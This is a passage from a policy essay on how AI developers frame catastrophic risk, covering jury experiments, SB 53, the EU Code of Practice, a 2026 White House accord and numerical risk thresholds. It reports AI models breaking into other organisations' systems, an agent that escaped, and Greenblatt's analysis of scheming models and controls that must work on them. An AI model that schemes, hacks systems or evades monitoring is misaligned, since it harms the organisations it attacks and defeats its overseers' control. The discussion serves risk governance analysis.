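If the 10% estimate covers every developer and systems that don't exist yet, as most executives' estimates do, a judge might also decide that it has little to do with an accident at a hospital. A risk report about the agent that escaped would be much more relevant. None of these routes would help after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts.

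### Whether jurors punish candour

Companies have a practical reason to worry about writing their estimates down. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), the economist W. Kip Viscusi summarises two experiments he ran with nearly 700 people eligible for jury service. They read about deaths caused by a car's electrical system. The manufacturer had decided against a design change that would have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 per car. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants had to say whether they would add punitive damages and how much.

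Each participant read one version of the story. There were 489 people in the first experiment and 206 in the follow-up.

| What participants read about the company | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| It compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
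| It did the same, valuing a life at $3 million as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis, but the company didn't use it (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| It did an analysis and explained how similar ones had made its cars safer (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

A company that used the government's own figure for the value of a life, $3 million, faced ten times the penalty of a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the figure served as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to give the company a stronger incentive than it already had would need to go above it.

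Explaining why companies do such analyses brought the median award back to $1 million. It may also have made people less willing to punish, but with only about 100 people per group, the difference between 85% and 76% could be due to chance.

Real juries have done similar things. In 1973 a General Motors engineer valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a burning Chevrolet, after hearing that a safer fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. Viscusi points out that the company's real mistake was to set the value of a life too low. At $7 million per life, a typical estimate by the time of the trial, the safety benefit was $77 per car, and General Motors should have moved the tank.

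He thinks such verdicts taught carmakers to stop analysing safety. When General Motors investigated its faulty ignition switches in 2014, after at least 13 deaths, its 315-page report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. The company had also told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, because a company can neglect safety for other reasons.

There are good reasons to be careful with the experiments. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004), the law professor Neil Vidmar criticised a book by Viscusi, Cass Sunstein and others. The oil company Exxon, which was fighting a huge punitive award at the time, had largely funded the research behind the book. Vidmar objected that the mock trials were very brief, favoured the plaintiffs and left out the arguments a defendant would make. He also found that punitive damages are rare in practice.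 Florida's state courts averaged about 23 such awards a year from 1989 to 1998, and about 7% of them were in product liability cases.

Judges also reduce or overturn many of the largest awards. Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages* includes the best-known case, in which a jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million after a Pinto caught fire and badly burned a 13-year-old boy. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million. The judge in the Chevrolet case reduced the $4.8 billion to about $1.1 billion, which is still an enormous penalty. Vidmar's figures are therefore only partly reassuring to a large company.

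### How far the car cases carry over to AI

In Viscusi's experiments, participants punished a company for calculating that a safety measure wasn't worth its cost. None of them read about a company that had warned the public beforehand, so the results are more relevant to Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" than to an executive's p(doom). Viscusi didn't test whether jurors would treat a public warning as honesty or as proof that the company knew of the risk and carried on anyway.

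The company that did no analysis had reassured itself that the risk wasn't significant, which is close to calling it "acceptably low". Even so, 85% of participants wanted to punish it. The reassurance reduced the penalty but did little to prevent one.

Carmakers also knew which part they could move and what moving it would cost. AI developers often know neither, and the surest precaution may be not to build the model. That makes it harder for a lawyer to show jurors a cheap fix that the company refused, but easier to argue that the company should have stopped. The probability of an AI catastrophe is also much less certain than that of a fuel fire. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that mock jurors made their worst errors in applying negligence rules when the chance of an accident was low and the loss was large. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme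 example of such a case, at least for people who think the chance is low.

Viscusi's remedy is a legal "safe harbour". If a company followed the government's method and value for a life, plaintiffs couldn't introduce the analysis at trial unless the company did first. The company would lose this protection if the analysis supported a safety measure and the company refused it. A similar rule would be hard to write for AI because there is no official method for estimating the chance of catastrophe, and a company could choose assumptions that made almost any decision look worthwhile.

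SB 53 already contains a weaker kind of protection. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company can therefore be franker with officials than with the public. This may produce better estimates, but the people at risk won't see them.

### Objecting without a court

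Most company promises about catastrophe are voluntary, so a company can withdraw them without anyone's permission. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it published its reasons, which is roughly what SB 53 requires when a company changes a legally required framework.

Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. These checks can catch breaches of the policy but are much less useful against a decision to change it. Williams and Freund also note that a pause commitment makes releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction.

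Outside groups can object to a company's decision but have no power to reverse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes a recommendation to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The French developer Mistral objected to the institute's approach, telling Axios that it penalised companies that let others modify their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that Anthropic's policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm AI already does.

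The largest public objection came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

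The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, MIRI president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks report more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Because these people disagree about almost everything else in AI, they were unlikely to be repeating one faction's view. However, some had competing interests. For example, Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI.

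Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The comparison with its rivals is probably fair, since Anthropic's framework scored highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues. But having better safeguards than its rivals doesn't make a company safe, and critics were objecting to changes in the policy Anthropic cited.

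The organisers wrote that they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Its rivals are also trying to build self-improving AI, but a company that publishes fewer warnings and promises avoids much of this criticism, even if it is taking the same risk.

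## How regulators and lawmakers read the two framings

Researchers have rarely asked regulators and lawmakers how they understand companies' statements about catastrophe, so there is little direct evidence. The indirect evidence is what officials say in public, the rules they write, and experiments on how people react to warnings. This evidence is limited because politicians choose their words with voters in mind, rules are compromises that companies help to shape, and most experiments study members of the public rather than officials.

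Officials can also misunderstand a warning. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. By September 2026, few people in Washington could have made that mistake.

### Coxon's resignation and the responses

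On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

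Stanciuc notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. Coxon believed that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he also said that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. That belief is the argument for Anthropic's "calculated bet", and Coxon treated it as a cause of the danger.

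Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The actual number was probably smaller, since X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause work on AI. He wrote that even AI's builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, includes responses from both parties. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington needed to "wake up". Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Republican Representative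 Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI.

The heads of the companies mostly shared Coxon's alarm, but they presented the danger as one that companies and governments could still manage. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness", and that pacing didn't mean stopping but development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported. Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight.

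On 14 September, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that helped only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day, Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a call from Trump during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. Trump was not entirely consistent, because he also took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

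Congress did not act quickly either. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether there would be a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

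Trump softened his tone in early November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. When Amodei outlined legislation that month to slow frontier model development, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

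### Warnings, hacks and an election

In July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The September alarm followed these disclosures, so Coxon's phrase may not have caused it.

Officials cited different reasons for wanting rules, or for not wanting them.

| Who | What they emphasised | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
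| Bernie Sanders | The builders' own admission of danger | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | "Rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked real systems | A vote on federal testing of AI systems |
| John Thune, Senate majority leader | The more consequential threats, and the race with other countries | Guardrails that don't slow American companies |
| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | American innovation | No overly burdensome rules |
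| Donald Trump | China and economic growth | No new rules |

Sanders responded most directly to the gamble framing, using the builders' own admission as his argument for stopping them. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, instead wrote that the hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They probably meant other people's doubts, since they had proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023 and introduced their testing bill in September 2025, long before the hacks.

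In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts, "taken together", demanded a strong response. The coalition wanted the government rather than the companies to set binding standards. The letter is on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

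The timing suggests that the warnings had an effect. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out, and found that the warnings had revived older proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was promoting a bill he had written with a Republican colleague to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate. However, these lawmakers already had their proposals and gained attention for them.

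The White House had also begun to change course months before Coxon resigned. Axios reported in May, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and attributed this partly to models that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces Trump's June executive order to Anthropic's April announcement about what its Mythos model could do. The government also used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access.

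Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was a different kind of warning from Hubinger's. The company described a specific ability in an existing model and withheld the model from the public, which fits the controllable-risk framing. Officials could respond immediately, for example by restricting access or asking for tests, whereas they can't work out which model to restrict from an estimated 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

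The election makes any explanation even harder. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and Johnson signalled that it would not act before leaving. Axios noted that Americans were also souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before most of them had heard of extinction estimates. A politician who called for AI safety in September 2026 may have been thinking of any of these things.

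The warnings probably had more effect on when lawmakers spoke than on what they wanted. The hacks gave them a concrete problem to write rules about, and politics limited what they could pass. This judgement is based on a few weeks of public statements and could be wrong about individual lawmakers. None of the officials quoted in these reports mentioned that Hubinger had also called the risk from present models "low". They may not have known, or they may have found the qualification less useful.

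### Why rules use the language of control

Lawmakers who think AI companies are taking an unacceptable gamble can try to ban it, as Sanders proposed. Those who want development to continue need some test for companies to pass, and they can write one using the terms of the controllable-risk framing: thresholds, safeguards, audits and acceptable risk. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish frameworks that include most of these.

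In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), another Reuters story, published by Ya Libnan. Under this duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering letting the government block a model it considered unsafe, which the company could challenge in federal court. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Still, a court can decide that a company's precautions were unreasonable even if the company thought them adequate.

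Officials can use this vocabulary in rules without believing that the risk is under control. Companies had already written safety frameworks, so officials had examples to copy. Officials may also have thought that companies would accept rules resembling what they already did. OpenAI, in turn, took wording from European rules for its 2026 framework for regulators, which allows it to deploy a model if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels".

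### How the EU lets companies define acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term refers to the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, including serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to fulfil those duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still fulfil the Act's duties.

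OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that follows the safety chapter takes roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
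2. For each of these four risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or keeps it off the market.
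5. It sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

The third step leaves the most important choice to the company. Suppose one developer privately estimates that its model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and another estimates 0.01% for its own. Both could define risk tiers by their models' abilities, argue that their safeguards are sufficient and call the remaining risk acceptable. The code gives no number that would rule out the first model, although HSE does give one for the risks it regulates.

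The code is still more demanding than most of the companies' own frameworks. It requires a judgement about the overall risk, which Collman and colleagues found missing from the frameworks they examined. A developer must also justify its criteria to a regulator that can disagree. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

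How much this matters depends on whether the AI Office rejects weak justifications. If it accepts whatever companies submit, their own view of tolerable risk becomes the legal standard. If it compares the submissions and requires companies with weaker justifications to match the stronger ones, Europe could develop a common limit without first setting a number. The AI Office would need enough technical staff to challenge the developers, who will know far more about their own models.

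### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, with four layers. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

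The summer's hacks clearly influenced the accord, under which companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

| | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Voluntary, with no new legal duties |
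| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The company, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The four layers set no acceptable level |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office | An external auditor or evaluator |
| If safeguards fall short | The company may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable | The board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
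| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act | None |

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, if a company promises to review every alert from its monitoring system within an hour, an auditor can check that it does. But unless someone also tests what the system fails to catch, the company could pass the audit even if the system misses the most dangerous behaviour.

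The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies wanted to give the public and their customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend". He called the accord a start. One of its purposes was therefore to reassure people, and outside checks would give them more reason for confidence than a company's word alone.

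The accord also shows that the controllable-risk framing is politically convenient, because people can support controls and audits without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Amodei, who has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, signed it alongside Huang, who has described the risks as overblown, and Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. They would have found it harder to agree on a limit to the chance of catastrophe.

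In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards are final.

### Dread, control and the demand for regulation

Research on other hazards helps explain why the two framings might lead to different demands. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of technologies and activities. In one study, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club and 15 risk experts ranked 30 hazards. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th.

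The experts' judgements closely followed estimates of each hazard's annual deaths. Laypeople also considered other qualities. Slovic found that many of these qualities tended to occur together, and he called this group "dread". It includes a perceived lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The more dread people associated with a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

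"Gambling with our lives" suggests almost all of these qualities: the danger is deadly, someone else controls it, and the people exposed didn't choose it. "We have safeguards for each capability threshold" emphasises control instead. Slovic's findings suggest that the gamble framing would increase support for strict regulation, even among people who give the same estimate of the odds.

His studies did not test that prediction, though, because they compared different hazards rather than different descriptions of one hazard. The groups were small and ranked the hazards in the 1970s. It is also unclear whether officials would respond like the students or the experts. AI experts have no past catastrophes from which to count annual deaths, so their judgements may be less stable than expert judgements of nuclear power were.

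Slovic also observed that a small accident can have large consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His example was Three Mile Island, where a nuclear plant accident in 1979 killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and enormous costs for the industry. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had a similar effect. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but senators cited the hacks as proof that AI agents could cause havoc.

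### Experiments on warnings about AI

The best experimental study of warnings about catastrophic AI risk is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

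The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, people were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that fearing extinction more makes the public worry less about everything else.

The experiments are less informative about governments. Participants read only a few headlines, which is brief exposure compared with months of news coverage. Unlike survey participants, legislators also have limited time to act on their concerns. A senator who worries about both extinction and discrimination may have only one chance to get an AI bill passed that year.

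For an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a nonprofit to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information, and they emphasised either ethical or economic questions. Legislators engaged with the stories, for example by clicking on links, about as much as with the expert information, even though AI is a technical subject.

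This suggests that one vivid resignation post could attract as much interest from legislators as a risk report of more than 100 pages. It doesn't show that they would believe the post or vote differently because of it. The emails also didn't compare a controlled risk with a gamble. A better test would give legislative staff or regulators the same facts about a model in the two framings, then ask how likely they think a catastrophe is, who should control the risk and what rules they would support.

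### Whether talk of catastrophe is marketing

Some critics think officials are responding to a sales pitch. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In the 1950s, cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the developers can control what they build.

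He points out that Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models and then didn't observe one. He also notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had adopted in the United States.

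Critics make three accusations: that warnings sell products and shares, that they distract from present harms, and that they lead to rules the companies like. Any one of these could be true without the others.

The accusation about sales explains the September episode poorly, though it is plausible in general, because a technology that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. But Coxon told people not to trust his former employer, left the industry and denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". AI-related shares also fell around the world after company leaders called for a slowdown. A fall in other companies' shares doesn't prove that Anthropic's executives were sincere, but causing one would be an odd aim weeks before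 a listing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) formalises the critics' argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction. The argument's main premise is that such talk increases investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and directs public discussion and legislation towards the future. The other is that these effects distract people from present harms.

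Swoboda and colleagues doubt several of the causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a recent year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the increased concern about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics and others without the same financial interest signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

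European law provides evidence on both sides. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added the duties on systemic risk later, as concern about these models grew, so the companies issuing the warnings ended up with more obligations. But according to The National Law Review, the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules aimed most directly at present harms will therefore take effect after those for frontier models. Concerns about cost and unfinished technical standards could explain the delay even if talk of extinction distracted no one.

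The accusation that companies want favourable rules is the most credible, because a company can sincerely fear catastrophe and still prefer regulation that suits it. In 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk by default, as TIME reported. The final AI Act largely followed that approach.

Whether a rule helps large companies depends on its details. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion but 10% for one that takes in $500 million, so a rule that imposed this cost on both would favour the larger one. SB 53 avoids much of this problem because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks would have a stronger case if he could show that Amodei's proposals would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

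Trump and his adviser both opposed the proposals, but for nearly opposite reasons. His adviser saw them as regulatory capture that would enrich Anthropic, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule is unlikely to both enrich Anthropic and bankrupt it.

People also warned about losing control of intelligent machines long before anyone could profit from them. ABC7 Los Angeles notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. The early date and Turing's reputation don't make the prediction right, but they make marketing an unlikely explanation for it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

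Critics who focus on fear as marketing can overlook the more ordinary kind, which is to tell people that a product is safe. A "low" risk rating or a promise of outside audits benefits a company if it persuades officials that stricter rules are unnecessary. Regulators can respond to frightening and comforting claims in much the same way, by asking for evidence and checking whether the company supports rules that would cost it money.

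## How framing bears on the risk a company is willing to take

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or change. A company has a threshold only if someone sets one, but every company has an appetite, which outsiders can partly infer from its behaviour.

Banks clearly distinguish between risk thresholds and risk appetite. The threshold regulators set under the international Basel rules is that a bank's core capital must be at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. A cautious bank might aim for 13%, which reflects its appetite, and tell managers to act if the figure falls below 11%. After the 2008 financial crisis, international guidelines made a bank's board responsible for approving its risk appetite.

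Regulators also set the thresholds in aviation and nuclear power. The FAA's limit is one in a billion per flight hour, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An airline or power company can choose to be safer than the regulator requires, but it can't expect a looser limit because a competitor is careless.

AI companies mostly assess their own risks and decide for themselves how much to accept. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board, which normally has no vote on the assessment. Most rivals describe less structure than this. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero.

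### Numerical limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that AI companies say directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but it is much harder to apply because nobody can estimate the harm reliably.

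"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack. It estimates that 200 people a year would seek the model's help and that its filters would stop 95% of them, leaving ten. To stay within the limit, the model could raise each of those ten people's chance of success by at most about 0.01 percentage points. If the filters stopped only 80%, 40 people would get help, and the limit per person would fall to 0.0025 points.

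The company could then look for tests that show when a model gives that much help. All the inputs are uncertain. If 2,000 people tried instead of 200, for example, the limits would be ten times too loose. But an outsider could see which guess the decision depended on and dispute it.

Koessler and colleagues also saw how a company could misuse a numerical limit. Its staff would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and motivated reasoning could lead them to do so even if they were honest. A company could also use a rival's recklessness as an excuse for exceeding the limit. The researchers thought that regulators would ultimately be the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

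Progress on setting thresholds has since been slow. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as a way to keep risks "within tolerable levels" but calls setting thresholds challenging. An OECD.AI summary of discussions at the AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, puts its comparison with aviation under the heading "Beware the analogy". In August 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by Schuett, Choi and colleagues, still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

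xAI did publish numbers that month. Its framework allowed a model to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test of honesty. These are limits on test scores, and xAI didn't explain how much catastrophic risk would remain at either one. A company can have precise numbers and still leave its risk appetite unstated.

### Whether companies could prove that their models are safe

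A stricter approach would require a high-assurance safety case, an auditable demonstration that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that AI companies probably wouldn't produce one if progress was fast.

He suggested that such arguments might have to show that the existential risk from a company stays below 0.25% over its lifetime. He guessed that this limit would be roughly acceptable on common moral views, though he had some sympathy for 1%. Even 0.25% is strict, because it has to cover every model the company releases. If the company released 20, each could carry a risk of about 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A single release with a 0.5% risk would be double the lifetime limit.

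Greenblatt gave a company less than a 20% chance of succeeding if, within four years, it built AI that could outperform top human experts at virtually all remote work. The company would have to protect the model from the most capable national hackers, even in their highest-priority operations, and show that the model wasn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. Even if the evidence was unusually favorable, he thought he might still put the chance of scheming at 3%, twelve times the limit. The company would then need controls that worked on a scheming model, and he saw perhaps a 40% chance that these couldn't reduce the risk tenfold without burdening the company too much.

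Greenblatt also didn't expect a company to stop if it failed. A pause might last many years and leave it unable to compete. He thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. He expected executives to agree, partly because they would be more optimistic than he was about how responsibly they would behave. He doubted that companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, or about 40% over a decade.

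These are one person's judgements, and they depend heavily on his view that scheming is hard to rule out. But he predicted some of what followed. He noticed that Anthropic's policy described itself as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but didn't directly make that commitment elsewhere in the text. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped the idea of meeting such a limit regardless of what its rivals did. He also expected companies to delay only briefly for safety, and OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 fits that. He wrote that almost no company was publicly interested in coordinating a slowdown, which is no longer true.

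Greenblatt also worried about tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad. A company that runs such a test has already decided how much risk to take, whatever it writes about the result.

### How each framing could change a company's appetite

Describing catastrophe as a controllable risk can make a company bolder, because staff may treat a passed test as permission to proceed. Testers can report that they found no dangerous ability, but someone still has to decide whether they looked hard enough and whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Calling the model "below the threshold" can make these questions seem settled. Limits can also loosen over time, because the people who set them learn what the company would have to give up to keep each one as a model approaches it. Each revision may have a good technical reason,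 even if nearly all of them make release easier.

The same language can make a company more careful. A written limit gives a junior engineer something to point to when a manager wants to launch, and gives other teams a deadline for building safeguards. Anthropic credits its earlier policies with this effect. It promises only to "strive to avoid" making its current safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them, so it evidently sees the danger that they could be weakened this way.

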